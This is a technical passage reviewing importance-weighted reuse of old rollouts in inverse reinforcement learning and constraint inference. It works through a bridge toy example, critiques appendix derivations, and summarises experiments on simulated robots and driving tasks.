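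The ten crossings show why. The behaviour policy takes the low, high and detour routes with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but their proportions in the recordings are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Weights based on these observed proportions are 0.2, 1.69 and 2.25. They reproduce the target's shares of 0.1, 0.675 and 0.225 exactly, because they correct for chance variation in this batch as well as for the difference between the policies. In a way this is trivial, since we already knew the target's probabilities. With ordinary weights, the shares still depend on the random draws, even though we need the data only to learn what happens on each route.

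The table compares estimates of how many planks the target policy uses per crossing. The true value is 0.6. The doubly robust estimate uses a rough model that predicts five planks for the low bridge.

| Method | Estimate from the ten crossings | Variance per crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weights | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Self-normalised weights | 0.41 | about 1.2 |
| Doubly robust | 0.58 | 0.007 |
| Estimated behaviour policy | 0.60 | close to 0 |
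| Fresh crossings by the target | – | 3.24 |

Self-normalising increases the variance here, although for the share of high crossings it would reduce it from 1.06 to 0.40. Fresh data give the highest variance, because the target rarely uses the low bridge and a small fresh sample may contain no costly crossings, while the old policy supplies plenty. With ordinary weights, one old crossing is worth more than 13 fresh ones for this estimate. The effective sample size counts it as only half a fresh one, because it depends only on the weights and not on the quantity being estimated.

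The bridge example overstates the method's benefit because it has deterministic outcomes and only one decision. Hanna and colleagues note that estimating b cannot correct for luck in the transitions or rewards, and that it introduces bias if some possible rollouts are absent from the data. They also found that letting the estimated policy depend on earlier states and actions can improve large-sample accuracy, even when the true policy depends only on the current state. *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) explains that using estimated probabilities works much like adding a doubly robust correction. A longer history lowers the variance of the ordinary estimator in large samples but increases its bias in small ones.

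These results assume that the family of policies fitted to the data includes the true one. If it does not, the errors can multiply along the rollout, as the ratios do. For instance, if the estimate of b is 5% too low at every step, the weight after 100 steps is 169 times too large. *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) gives an example in which the resulting bias grows exponentially with the horizon. Precup and colleagues proposed an alternative called tree backup, which does not require knowing b. It uses only the target's action probabilities, with current value estimates for the actions not taken. Over the medium and long run, it was the most accurate method in their comparison. However, it estimates values step by step, so it does not supply weights for whole rollouts.

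### Weights in inverse reinforcement learning

Researchers used importance weights to learn rewards from demonstrations well before they used them to learn constraints. The maximum-entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues needs the transition probabilities to calculate how likely each route is under the current reward. Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed that requirement. Their method looks for the distribution over rollouts that is closest in KL divergence to that of a baseline policy, while matching the demonstrations' average features to within a tolerance. The solution is

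p(τ) = Q(τ) · exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z(θ),

where Q(τ) is the rollout's probability under the baseline policy, f(τ) is now its list of feature totals, and θ holds the reward weights to be learned.

To improve θ, the algorithm needs the average features under this distribution. It estimates them from rollouts of an arbitrary policy b with self-normalised weights

w(τ) = [U(τ) / b(τ)] · exp(θ · f(τ)),

where U(τ) and b(τ) are the products of action probabilities under the baseline policy and under b. The transition probabilities cancel as before, and so does the unknown Z, because self-normalising removes any constant factor. When θ changes, the algorithm recalculates the weights and keeps the rollouts, without training a policy in between. On the bridge, one recording of each route from a uniformly random traveller is enough. With a uniform baseline, the weights are the exponentiated rewards 6, 3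 and 1, which give the unconstrained learner's probabilities exactly. A different reward would change these three numbers but would require no new crossings.

Boularias and colleagues tested the weighted method on a simulated racetrack with 5,100 states, where it learned nearly optimal driving from ten demonstrations and randomly generated rollouts. A version of the maximum-entropy method with a learned transition model did equally well. On a grid of 2,500 cells, the learned model was inaccurate, and the method that used it missed the reward at the goal. The weighted method recovered a reward similar to the expert's from ten random rollouts. It also learned to toss a ball into a cup in simulation, succeeding every time after 1,000 sampled rollouts, though the policy search started from slightly altered recordings of human throws rather than from scratch.

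Random rollouts are of little use when good behaviour is too rare to appear in them. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) therefore improves the sampling policy along with the reward. It writes the reward as a negative cost, so "cost" here means the whole objective and not a constraint. A neural network c_θ represents the cost, and a rollout τ drawn from a distribution q has weight exp(−c_θ(τ)) / q(τ). These weights are equal when q is proportional to exp(−c_θ(τ)), the maximum-entropy distribution for the current cost, so the best data for the estimate are on-policy. To approach this, the algorithm repeatedly collects a few rollouts, updates the cost using every rollout so far, and moves the sampling policy a limited distance towards lower cost. Since the stored rollouts come from many versions of the policy, the algorithm uses the pooled weights described earlier.

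Finn and colleagues also had to add demonstrations to the small batches of samples used for each update, because the objective often became unbounded without them. If no samples resemble the demonstrations, the network can keep lowering the demonstrations' cost without an offsetting increase in the estimate of Z. Poor coverage can therefore make training diverge, rather than just making an average slightly wrong.

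On a real two-armed robot, guided cost learning outperformed a version of Boularias and colleagues' method extended to use the same kind of network. Guided cost learning placed a dish in a rack on every attempt after 90 samples, while the older method failed every time with 100. When the robot poured almonds from one cup into another, 84.7% landed in the target cup with guided cost learning, compared with 10% with the older method. In simulation, giving the older methods more samples generally did not help, because the extra samples came from the same distribution as the first ones.

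Some earlier researchers had suggested dropping the weights. Finn and colleagues tested this on a simulated point mass whose true distribution of rollouts they knew. Without weights, the algorithm recovered roughly the right average path but greatly overestimated the variation around it.

The improvement in performance did not always extend to the learned cost. When Finn and colleagues discarded the pouring policy and trained a new one on the learned cost, the share of almonds in the cup fell to 34%. The samples had clustered around the current policy, so the cost was accurate only near the behaviour it had helped to produce. They wanted a robot that pours, so they could keep the policy and discard the cost. A constraint learned for use in a new environment must be accurate even in states that a good policy rarely visits.

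## Reweighting old rollouts inside constraint inference

Training a new policy after every change to the constraint takes the most computation in constraint inference, and Anwar and colleagues use importance weights to retrain less often. Their algorithm trains a policy, then updates the constraint network ζ up to ten times by comparing the expert with that policy before training again. By the tenth update, the rollouts come from a policy trained under an outdated version of ζ, and the weights have to correct for the difference.

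### The algorithm

Write ζ_old for the network at the last forward step and ζ_new for the current one. Each round has five steps:

1. Train a policy to maximise the reward under ζ_old.
2. Collect rollouts from this policy.
3. Give every state-action pair in the rollouts the weight ω(s, a) = ζ_new(s, a) / ζ_old(s, a).
4. Update ζ_new with the likelihood gradient, using the weighted rollouts in place of fresh ones.
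5. Estimate how far the policy that ζ_new calls for has moved from the trained one. If it has moved too far, or if this was the tenth update, start a new round. Otherwise return to step 2.

The gradient in step 4 is

∇ℒ ≈ (average of Σₜ ∇ log ζ_new(sₜ, aₜ) over expert rollouts) − (average of Σₜ ω(sₜ, aₜ) · ∇ log ζ_new(sₜ, aₜ) over old-policy rollouts).

The weights are all 1 at the first update of a round, so this is the ordinary gradient. The objective also includes a penalty proportional to 1 − ζ(τ) for each expert or sampled rollout, which discourages constraints that forbid more than necessary.

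In the algorithm as printed, the old policy generates new rollouts for every update, which saves policy training but not sampling. On their poster, Anwar and colleagues describe the purpose as reusing old samples, which would use the same weights but save both training and sampling.

Reweighting could save a lot of training. A user's installation notes for the released code, posted on the blog site CSDN under the title *Github*, include a command for an experiment on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot. The command appears to set 30 forward steps of 200,000 environment steps each, or 6 million in total, with ten constraint updates after each forward step. Training for 200,000 environment steps after every update would take 60 million.

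### Why the reward and the dynamics cancel

An ordinary importance weight needs the action probabilities of both policies. Here the target is the policy that ζ_new calls for, and since nobody has trained it yet, its action probabilities are unknown. The maximum-entropy model gets around this by giving the probability of a whole rollout directly:

p_new(τ) / p_old(τ) = [exp(β · r(τ)) · ζ_new(τ) / Z_new] / [exp(β · r(τ)) · ζ_old(τ) / Z_old]

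= ω(τ) · Z_old / Z_new,

where ω(τ) = ζ_new(τ) / ζ_old(τ) is the product of the single-step ratios. A rollout earns the same reward whichever learner produced it, so the reward cancels. In this model the dynamics only determine which rollouts are feasible, and a rollout that one learner has produced is feasible for both.

The ratio of the normalising constants is unknown, but the old rollouts provide an estimate of it. The average of ω(τ) under the old policy is

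ω̄ = Σ p_old(τ) · ω(τ) = Σ exp(β · r(τ)) · ζ_new(τ) / Z_old = Z_new / Z_old.

The exact weight is therefore ω(τ) / ω̄, the whole-rollout ratio divided by its average.

On the bridge, suppose ζ falls from 1 to 0.5 on each of the six planks. Then ω(τ) is 0.5⁶ = 1/64 for a low crossing and 1 for the other routes, and its average is 0.6/64 + 0.4 = 0.41. Dividing by this average gives weights of 0.038 and 2.44. The old learner took the low bridge on 60% of crossings, so the weighted share is 0.6 × 0.038 = 0.023. This is correct because the low route now has a weight of 6/64 = 0.094 out of a total of 4.094, and 0.094/4.094 = 0.023.

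After a single forward step, exact weights on enough old rollouts would also reproduce the earlier run of ten updates, in which fresh rollouts lowered ζ to 0.71 per plank and the learner's share of low crossings to 17%.

All this assumes the old rollouts follow the exponential rule. The experiments left out the entropy bonus, and without it a fully trained policy on the bridge would always take the low route. Every rollout would have the same weight, and the estimated share of low crossings would stay at 100% however far ζ fell. A neural network policy usually keeps some randomness during training, but there is no reason to expect the amount the formula assumes.

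The cost budget causes a further mismatch. In the forward step, a rollout's cost is 1 − ζ(τ), and the budget is close to zero. After the first update in the earlier run, ζ for the low route was 0.70, and under the exponential rule 51% of the learner's crossings were low. With a budget of 0.01, a trained policy could take the low route on only about 3% of crossings. According to the appendix, the forward step produces an exponential distribution over the allowed rollouts, but the derivation uses a separate multiplier λ for each rollout, zero for those within the budget and infinite for the rest. The algorithm uses one λ for all rollouts.

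The cancellation also fails when transitions are random. If the wind sometimes blew travellers onto the low bridge, a stricter ζ would lower the weights on those crossings as if they had become rarer, even though no policy could prevent them.

### From whole rollouts to single steps

The algorithm weights each step by the ratio for that step alone instead of the exact weight. The derivation in the appendix uses two substitutions to obtain this simpler weight.

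The appendix's derivation starts correctly, with the whole-rollout ratio divided by its average. It then sets that average to 1, although a few lines earlier the appendix gives it as Z_new / Z_old, which is 0.41 in the bridge example. Next, it replaces the average of a product over steps with a product of averages, which is valid only if the ratio at one step is independent of the ratios at all the others. The other steps leave a factor that is again close to Z_new / Z_old, and the derivation drops it on the grounds that early stopping keeps Z_new and Z_old about equal.

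The independence assumption causes more error than the missing average. If the steps were independent, dividing each single-step ratio by its own average would give the correct weight. But the steps on the bridge are completely dependent, because a traveller who steps on the first plank will cross all six. The exact weight multiplies the six reductions together, while the single-step weight applies only one of them to each plank.

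| Weights on the old rollouts | Estimated visits to each plank | Estimated visits to the high bridge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Single-step ratio | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Whole-rollout ratio | 0.009 | 0.30 |
| Whole-rollout ratio divided by its average | 0.023 | 0.73 |
| True values for the new learner | 0.023 | 0.73 |

The single-step estimate for the planks is 13 times too high. In the run of ten updates, single-step weights would lower ζ to 0.62 per plank instead of 0.71, and the new learner would take the low bridge on 8% of crossings instead of 17%. With no weights, ζ would fall to 0.55 and low-bridge crossings to 4%, so single-step weights correct only part of the error.

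This only makes ζ fall faster towards its correct value when the constraint is hard, but it can reverse the direction of the update when the constraint is soft. If the expert takes the low bridge on one crossing in ten, the true gradient at ζ = 0.5 is 0.1 − 0.023 = 0.077 per plank, so the algorithm should relax the constraint. Single-step weights give 0.1 − 0.30 = −0.20, so the algorithm tightens it further. Anwar and colleagues consider only hard constraints, which makes the approximation easier to defend.

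Single-step ratios have lower variance than whole-rollout ratios. A HalfCheetah rollout lasts 1,000 steps. If ζ falls by 1% in some region, a rollout that spends 500 steps there has a whole-rollout ratio of 0.99^500 ≈ 0.0066, while one that never enters has a ratio of 1, so a few rollouts can dominate the average. The single-step ratios are 0.99 inside the region and 1 outside it.

The released code may offer both kinds of weight. The HalfCheetah command in *Github* includes an option named "-psis", which probably stands for per-step importance sampling, and the grid-world command omits it. If so, the code uses per-step weights only when that option is set. The commands don't show whether the code divides the weights by their average, which would make it more accurate than the printed formula for whole rollouts.

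### When to stop reusing the rollouts

The weights become less reliable as the policies move apart, so the algorithm of Anwar and colleagues stops updating ζ and trains a new policy once the estimated divergence between the policies passes a limit. Scobee and Sastry instead use a KL threshold to end the search for constraints altogether. They preferred this threshold to the likelihood because the likelihood depends on the number of demonstrations.

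The KL divergence between two policies depends on which of them supplies the average, so there are two tests. The forward divergence averages over the old policy and the reverse divergence over the new one. The paper gives an upper bound for each, using whole-rollout ratios even though the gradient uses single-step ones:

forward divergence ≤ 2 · log ω̄

reverse divergence ≤ (average of (ω(τ) − ω̄) · log ω(τ) over old rollouts) / ω̄

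The limits in the experiments are 10 for the forward bound and 2.5 for the reverse bound. When ζ falls from 1 to 0.5 on all six planks, the values are:

| | Printed bound | Exact divergence | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | −1.79 | 1.60 | 10 |
| Reverse | 2.40 | 0.80 | 2.5 |

The forward bound must be wrong, because a divergence cannot be negative and, with the main text's definition of ω, the bound is negative whenever the average ratio is below 1. This is usually the case when the constraint is tightening. The appendix defines ω for this calculation as the old ζ divided by the new one, then substitutes a result that holds only for the new divided by the old. The forward test can stop the updates only if the average ratio exceeds 148, and on the bridge that average cannot exceed 2.5.

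The old rollouts are enough to estimate the forward divergence directly, as log ω̄ minus the average of log ω(τ), so no bound is necessary.

This mistake probably does little harm, because the forward test would be redundant even with the right formula. The reverse bound equals the sum of the two divergences (1.60 + 0.80 = 2.40), so keeping it under 2.5 keeps each divergence under 2.5 as well.

The reverse test is not strict enough to justify the single-step weights, however. The change on the bridge passes it, yet the normalising constants differ by a factor of 2.4 and the estimated plank visits by a factor of 13. Long rollouts make the problem worse. Suppose half of the old HalfCheetah rollouts spend 500 steps in a region, the other half never enter it, and ζ falls by 1% there. The reverse bound is then 2.48, again just under the limit. Under the exponential rule, the average time in the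 region should fall from 250 steps per rollout to about 3, but the single-step weights reduce it only to 248.

The algorithm also runs the check after each update and does not undo an update that exceeds the limit, so a single large change to ζ can take the policy well past it.

### Tightening and relaxing

Old rollouts are much better evidence about a stricter constraint than about a looser one. Suppose ζ for the whole low route falls from 1 to 0.01. The old learner took the low bridge on 60% of crossings, and these rollouts now get almost no weight. The other 40% keep equal weights, so the effective sample size is 41% of the data.

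Now suppose ζ was 0.01 at the last forward step and rises to 1. The old learner took the low bridge on only 1.5% of crossings, and each of them now has 100 times the weight of any other crossing. The effective sample size is 4%. The true share of low crossings is 60%, but a batch of 100 rollouts would give an estimate of 50% if it contained one, 67% if it contained two, and zero if it contained none. The batch has a 23% chance of containing none, and in that case every ratio is 1 and both stopping tests give zero, so neither reveals that low crossings are missing.

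The reverse test can't distinguish the two directions, because swapping the policies doesn't change the sum of the divergences. The sum is 2.70 for either of these changes, just over the limit. For a change between 1 and 0.5 per plank it is 2.40 in both directions, so the algorithm would keep using the old rollouts. Their effective sample size is 42% if ζ is falling but only 6% if it is rising. A limit on the effective sample size would at least separate these cases, provided the batch contained some low crossings.

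A mistaken prohibition is therefore hard to undo from old data. If the expert often uses the forbidden route, the demonstrations will raise ζ whatever the rollouts contain, but the rollouts are a poor guide to when to stop raising it. If the demonstrations do not include the route, nothing may raise ζ. In the earlier example, three demonstrations that all used the high bridge could lead to a ban on the detour. The learner would then avoid the detour too, so the gradient there would be about zero. The penalty on forbidding too much would not help, since it applies only to rollouts in the data.

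Fresh rollouts from the current learner would have the same gap at first. But if ζ rose for some other reason, perhaps because the network generalised from similar states, a newly trained learner would start using the detour, and its rollouts would show the effect of the change. The old rollouts would still contain hardly any detours.

The algorithm as printed samples only from the latest policy. One simple remedy would be to keep some rollouts from the first, unconstrained learner. If they made up half the data, and the learner with ζ = 0.01 supplied the rest, the pooled weights of Metelli and colleagues would raise the effective sample size for the return to ζ = 1 from 4% to 71%. The early rollouts include violations, but in a simulator these have already happened, and the rollouts are easy to store.

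### The experiments

Anwar and colleagues tested the algorithm on three simulated tasks. In each task, an agent could earn more reward by doing something the expert would not do.

LapGridWorld is a rectangular track on an 11 × 11 grid. The agent gets a reward of 3 each time it moves onto a tile marked with a dollar sign. The designers want the agent to travel clockwise around the track, but it can get more reward by stepping back and forth on one tile. The learner received a single demonstration of 200 steps.

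The other two tasks use simulated robots that earn reward for covering distance and can move backwards more easily than forwards. The constraint forbids them from going further back than x = −3. The learner received ten demonstrations for HalfCheetah, which has 18 state dimensions, and 45 for Ant, a four-legged robot with 113. The experiments used five random seeds for LapGridWorld and ten for each robot task.

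They measured reward in a version of the environment that ends the episode at the first violation, and counted violations per step in the version without constraints. Their two baselines also use a network to separate expert behaviour from the learner's:

- The first is a classifier that learns to distinguish the expert's rollouts from those of an unconstrained agent. Its output then serves as ζ, with no further updates.
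- The second adapts generative adversarial imitation learning, in which a policy and a classifier train against each other. It adds log ζ to the reward, so it learns a penalty instead of a constraint.

The weighted algorithm and the adversarial baseline both reached about the expert's level on all three tasks, while the classifier did much worse. Of the methods compared, the classifier is the closest to using old data without correction. Its poor performance suggests that rollouts from the unconstrained agent are not enough to learn the constraint, which would make sense if later learners find new ways to break it.

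The adversarial baseline performed poorly when the researchers transferred the learned constraints to other robots. They applied the constraint from the Ant experiment directly to an Ant with two disabled legs. A simple point robot has only its position in common with Ant, so for that transfer they first retrained ζ on Ant using position alone. The point robot earns reward by circling the origin at a distance of 10, so the forbidden region covers part of its circle. Over five seeds, the new robots reached the expert's level only with the weighted algorithm's constraint. With either baseline's constraint, they committed no violations but earned less than an agent that ignored the constraint, which suggests that the baselines had forbidden far too much.

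These results support the whole method, including the policy training and the likelihood objective, but they do not isolate the effect of the weights. Anwar and colleagues therefore ran an ablation on HalfCheetah with five seeds. They tested the method with both the weights and early stopping, with each alone, and with neither, and varied the number of updates per forward step. They conclude from the learning curves that both components matter. The comparison covers only one task and does not include whole-rollout weights or weights divided by their average, so it shows that a rough correction helped, but not that the single-step ratio was the best one available.

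### What later methods kept

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) keeps the weights but returns to the whole-rollout ratio. The method takes a confidence level, such as 70%, and learns a constraint that should be at least as strict as the true one with that probability. Its network evaluates a whole rollout by comparing it with each demonstration, so there is no single-step ζ from which to form a per-step ratio.

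This avoids the independence assumption, but the paper's formula does not divide by the average weight. As a result, the estimate for the high bridge in the bridge example is 0.30 when it should be 0.73. When ζ is falling, the weights add up to too little, so the gradient is biased towards relaxing the constraint everywhere, and when ζ is rising, it is biased towards tightening it.

The method did well in tests on five robot tasks and two driving tasks, each repeated 50 times. At a confidence level of 70%, the rate of violations during training fell below 30% on every robot task except the one in which a cart balances a pole. The robot tasks had random noise in their transitions, so the cancellation behind the weights was only approximate. The experiments vary the confidence level and the number of demonstrations but not the weights, so it is unclear how much the missing average matters in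 practice.

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes the method without any weights, using the ordinary gradient for the current policy. The paper retests this maximum-likelihood approach on robot and driving tasks and compares it with a classifier, an adversarial method, and the paper's own variational method, which learns a distribution over constraints. The classifier here continues to learn as the policy changes, unlike the one in the original experiments. The table gives the percentage of test rollouts that broke the true constraint, averaged over five seeds for the robot tasks and three for driving.

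| Task | Maximum likelihood | Classifier | Adversarial | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 40 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| Ant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Pole balancing | 73 | 58 | 100 | 39 |
| Walker | 19 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Swimmer | 88 | 84 | 42 | 59 |
| Driving, speed limit | 31 | 33 | 14 | 24 |
| Driving, minimum distance | 41 | 33 | 19 | 31 |

The 40% for HalfCheetah and the much lower original result measure different things. Here, a rollout counts as a violation if it breaks the constraint even once in 1,000 steps. A single breach might barely affect the average per step that Anwar and colleagues reported. The classifier's results are close to those of the maximum-likelihood method on most tasks, so its poor results in the original experiments may have been due more to its outdated comparison data than to its objective.

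A method can have a low violation rate without having found the right constraint. On the driving tasks, the adversarial method broke the constraints least often but drove so badly that its average reward was negative. In grid worlds where the true constraint is easy to see, Liu and colleagues found that most methods forbade more than they should, including the maximum-likelihood method, even though it penalizes this. Most of the resulting policies still matched the expert's closely, since a learner that follows the expert's route rarely enters the wrongly forbidden cells.

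## Using old data without weights: the two-player game and relabelled replay

Importance weights are necessary because the likelihood gradient requires an average over the current learner's rollouts. Some methods avoid them by changing the objective to one that uses an average over all past learners, whose rollouts are already stored. Others use the old data only to train the policy, one transition at a time, which works because an old transition still correctly shows what an action leads to.

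### Constraint inference as a game

Kim, Swamy and colleagues, in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, treat constraint inference as a zero-sum game. One player chooses a policy that earns a high reward, and the other chooses a cost function that makes this policy look worse than the expert. Write J(π, f) for the expected total of a function f over a rollout of policy π, and π_E for the expert's policy. The game is

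max over c, max over λ ≥ 0, min over π of [J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc)],

where c comes from a fixed class of functions that includes the true cost c*. The algorithm repeats two steps:

1. Train a policy πᵢ to maximise the reward, subject to J(πᵢ, cᵢ) ≤ J(π_E, cᵢ).
2. Choose cᵢ₊₁ to maximise the sum of J(πⱼ, c) − J(π_E, c) over all policies trained so far, minus a small penalty on the size of c.

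The budget in step 1 is the expert's own cost under the current guess, so nobody has to specify one. The expert must be safe but doesn't have to be optimal.

Step 2 gives every past policy equal weight. If the algorithm stores the same number of rollouts from each policy, a plain average over the stored rollouts is the right estimate, and reweighting them to resemble the latest policy's rollouts would be a mistake. The algorithm should store only rollouts from the finished policy of each round, not everything recorded during training.

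A variant of the bridge example shows why the earlier policies matter. Suppose both bridges are dangerous, the expert always takes the detour, and c assigns each route a value between 0 and 1. The first learner has no constraint and always takes the low bridge. The algorithm then sets the low bridge's value to 1, so the second learner takes the high bridge. If the next c is chosen using only the second learner, the high bridge gets a positive value, and the penalty on the size of c returns the low bridge's value to 0. The third learner goes back to the low bridge, and the cycle repeats forever. If c is chosen using both learners, both bridges get positive values, and every later learner takes the detour.

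Small gradient steps on fresh rollouts can also prevent the cycle, because c then changes gradually and retains the effect of earlier rounds. The theorem of Kim and colleagues allows any "no-regret" rule for updating c. Regret is how much better the best single cost function would have done in hindsight, and a no-regret rule is one whose average regret per round tends to zero. Let ε̄ be this average, divided by the number of steps T in a rollout. The argument is as follows:

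- In hindsight, the best single cost function does at least as well as c*. The average of J(πᵢ, c*) − J(π_E, c*) over the rounds is therefore at most the average of J(πᵢ, cᵢ) − J(π_E, cᵢ), plus ε̄T.
- Each πᵢ satisfies the constraint it was trained under, so J(πᵢ, cᵢ) − J(π_E, cᵢ) is never positive.
- On average over the rounds, the learners' true cost therefore exceeds the expert's by at most ε̄T.

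The expert always satisfies the constraint in step 1, so every πᵢ also earns at least the expert's reward. (The printed proof reverses the two terms of the final inequality, but the version for several tasks has them in the right order.)

The guarantee therefore applies to the average policy, which picks one of the past policies at random before each rollout. At least one past policy must do as well as the average, but the theorem doesn't show which, and it may not be the last. In rock–paper–scissors, for example, two players who always respond to each other's past frequencies keep changing their moves, even as the frequencies approach one third each. Sometimes, though, the last policy is better than the average. After 100 rounds of the two-bridge example, the average policy breaks the constraint on 2% of crossings, while the last policy never does.

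The bound is also loose. For rollouts of 1,000 steps, an ε̄ of 0.01 allows an excess cost of 10. Standard no-regret rules shrink ε̄ as 1/√N over N rounds, so reducing it tenfold takes 100 times as many rounds, each with its own forward step. Kim and colleagues ran 10 or 20 rounds. Their theorem also assumes a convex class of cost functions, which neural networks generally do not form.

Their experiments also compared data sources. The learner controlled a simulated four-legged robot and had to infer a limit on its speed or position from 20 demonstrations. The alternative data came from a single exploratory training run, from which the researchers kept only rollouts with more reward than the expert's, adapting an earlier method by Chou, Berenson and Ozay. Both methods fitted the constraint in the same way, and the results are averages over three seeds.

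| Constraint | Learner data | Error in the learned constraint | True cost relative to the expert's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | One round of the game | 0.052 | −270 |
| Position | Ten rounds | 0.000 | −134 |
| Position | One exploratory run | 0.311 | +1,958 |
| Speed | One round of the game | 0.249 | +244 |
| Speed | Ten rounds | 0.006 | +22 |
| Speed | One exploratory run | 0.246 | +135 |

For the speed limit, the exploratory data gave about the same error as the first round of the game, so the advantage came from the later rounds. Old data seem most useful when they come from learners trained under a series of different constraints.

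### Mixtures of stored policies

*Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) also keeps every past policy, but in theory its method depends only on the one with the lowest cost. The method chooses c to make that lowest cost as high as possible while keeping the expert within a fixed budget. The paper proves that the last policy converges to the expert's if no other policy earns the same reward as the expert.

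This guarantee for the last policy depends on the expert being optimal. If the expert earns as much reward as the true constraint allows, any stored policy that earns more must break that constraint. So at least one cost function, the true one, puts all of these policies over budget at once. Once the algorithm finds such a function, the next learner cannot repeat any of them.

The minimum cost over a growing list of past policies is hard to optimise, so the practical version maximises the average cost of a weighted mixture of them, but this loses the guarantee. For example, with a budget of 1 and two past policies, costs of 10 and 0 have a higher average than costs of 2 and 2, but only the second pair rules out both policies.

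The weights in this mixture favour policies and rollouts that look unlike the demonstrations, so that the algorithm does not penalise expert-like behaviour in the learner's data. They are not importance weights, and Gaurav and colleagues found that they helped only slightly. The algorithm stores policies rather than their rollouts, and reruns some of these policies in every round. Outside a simulator, rerunning early policies would repeat their constraint violations, even though their original rollouts could have served the same purpose.

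On two grid worlds and two pole-balancing tasks, the mean squared error of the learned constraint was between 0.02 and 0.08, compared with 0.11 to 0.27 for the method of Anwar and colleagues. The methods also differ in their objectives and in how they enforce the constraint, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the mixture.

### Rescoring stored transitions

Constraint inference uses most of its samples to train policies, and reusing old data can reduce the number of new samples needed, whatever the objective. A stored transition consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The learned cost c(s, a) depends only on the state and action, so the algorithm can recalculate it with the latest c whenever it reuses the transition.

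If the algorithm learns values one step at a time, it does not need importance weights either. Let Q_c(s, a) be the expected total cost of taking action a in state s and then following the current policy π. For each stored transition, the algorithm moves its estimate of Q_c(s, a) towards

c(s, a) + γ · Q_c(s′, a′), with a′ drawn from π(· | s′).

The data provide only the next state s′, whose probability depends on the environment, and the algorithm draws a′ from the current policy. The data still need to cover the actions that this policy might take.

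In the bridge example, suppose c assigns a cost of 1 to each plank of the low bridge and there is no discounting. From one recorded low crossing, the algorithm can work backwards to find that the remaining cost is 1 at the last plank and 6 at the first. The learner with the soft budget takes the low bridge with probability 0.1, so its expected cost is 0.6. This figure is correct even if 60% of the recorded crossings are low. If c changes to assign a cost only to the third plank, the same recording gives an expected cost of 0.1.

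Hugessen and colleagues train their policy in this way with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard off-policy algorithm. SAC learns a value function (the critic) from a replay buffer and trains the policy to maximise this value plus an entropy bonus. The buffer holds up to a million transitions, and they update c every 5,000 environment steps, so the data can come from policies trained under about 200 successive versions of c.

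However, the update to c still uses an average over the current policy, so it needs fresh rollouts even though relabelling reduces the work in the forward step. The critic cannot easily replace these rollouts because it estimates the learner's total cost for one c, while the gradient depends on how often the learner visits each state-action pair.

*The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) combines relabelling with the game to learn a reward instead of a constraint. The algorithm stores transitions without rewards and calculates each reward when it draws the transition from the replay buffer. The learned reward responds to all past policies. When the expert's transitions were added to the buffer, the learner reached 90% of the expert's performance sooner on all four of the paper's simulated robot tasks.

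They also propose using pessimistic value estimates, which are low for behaviour outside the data, to keep the learner close to what the expert or past learners did. This is sensible for imitation, but it could be a drawback in constraint inference, because the evidence for a constraint is rewarding behaviour that the expert avoided, and a learner that stays close to the demonstrations finds little of it.

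### Removing the multiplier

The method of Hugessen and colleagues also omits the multiplier λ. They prove that λ is redundant if every non-negative multiple of an allowed cost function is also allowed. In that case,

max over c, max over λ ≥ 0, min over π of [J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc)]

= max over c, min over π of [J(π_E, r − c) − J(π, r − c)].

The two expressions are equal. The first is at least as large as the second because λ could be 1, and it is no larger because λc is itself an allowed cost function. For example, a cost of 1 per plank with a multiplier of 0.43 is the same as a cost of 0.43 per plank with a multiplier of 1. The second expression is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with part of the reward already known. Hugessen and colleagues also prove that if rewards and costs are linear functions of the same features, any solution to the inverse reinforcement learning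 problem solves the constraint problem.

A network with outputs between 0 and 1 does not meet the condition, so their best version uses an unbounded output, with a penalty that keeps the cost of the expert's state-action pairs close to zero. The theorem of Kim and colleagues requires a compact class of cost functions, which rules out an unbounded one, but it does not cover neural networks even with bounded outputs.

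The result seems to conflict with the earlier example, in which a learned penalty of 1.5 on a forbidden path worth 10 became too small once the best alternative was worth only 8. Hugessen and colleagues address this by treating the learned function as a cost and finding a new multiplier for each new task. In the example, any multiplier above 4/3 would make the agent avoid the forbidden path again.

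They compared their method with the maximum-likelihood and adversarial methods on the five robot tasks from the benchmark by Liu, Luo and colleagues. Across all five tasks, it earned significantly more reward before the first violation than the maximum-likelihood method on all four summary statistics, and had significantly fewer violations on three of them. On individual tasks, at least one version of the method earned clearly more reward on three of the five, and the confidence intervals overlapped on the other two. They also tested it on HalfCheetah with violations in 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations. It earned more than the maximum-likelihood method each time, but the difference was significant only at 20%.

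These experiments do not show how much the replayed data contributed, because the two methods differ in their base learner as well as in the multiplier. The maximum-likelihood method used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns from fresh samples. Hugessen and colleagues tried to build the older method on SAC, but none of the six settings they tested worked consistently. They also found that results varied widely between seeds, and they do not claim their approach is always better. Still, the comparison shows that a method trained on relabelled old data, without importance weights, can be competitive.

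### Learning values without a cost function

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, do not learn a cost function at all. Their method, SafeQIL, learns a single value function that combines reward and safety. A classifier φ(s) estimates the probability that a state belongs to the demonstrations, and each step in effect earns

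φ(s) · r(s, a) + (1 − φ(s)) · log φ(s).

With a task reward of 1, this is about 0.15 when φ is 0.5, and −4.55 when φ is 0.01. SafeQIL also reduces the value of an unfamiliar state if it exceeds the value of the closest demonstrated step. (The printed formula selects the demonstration state with the lowest cosine similarity, which would be the least similar one, so this is presumably a slip.)

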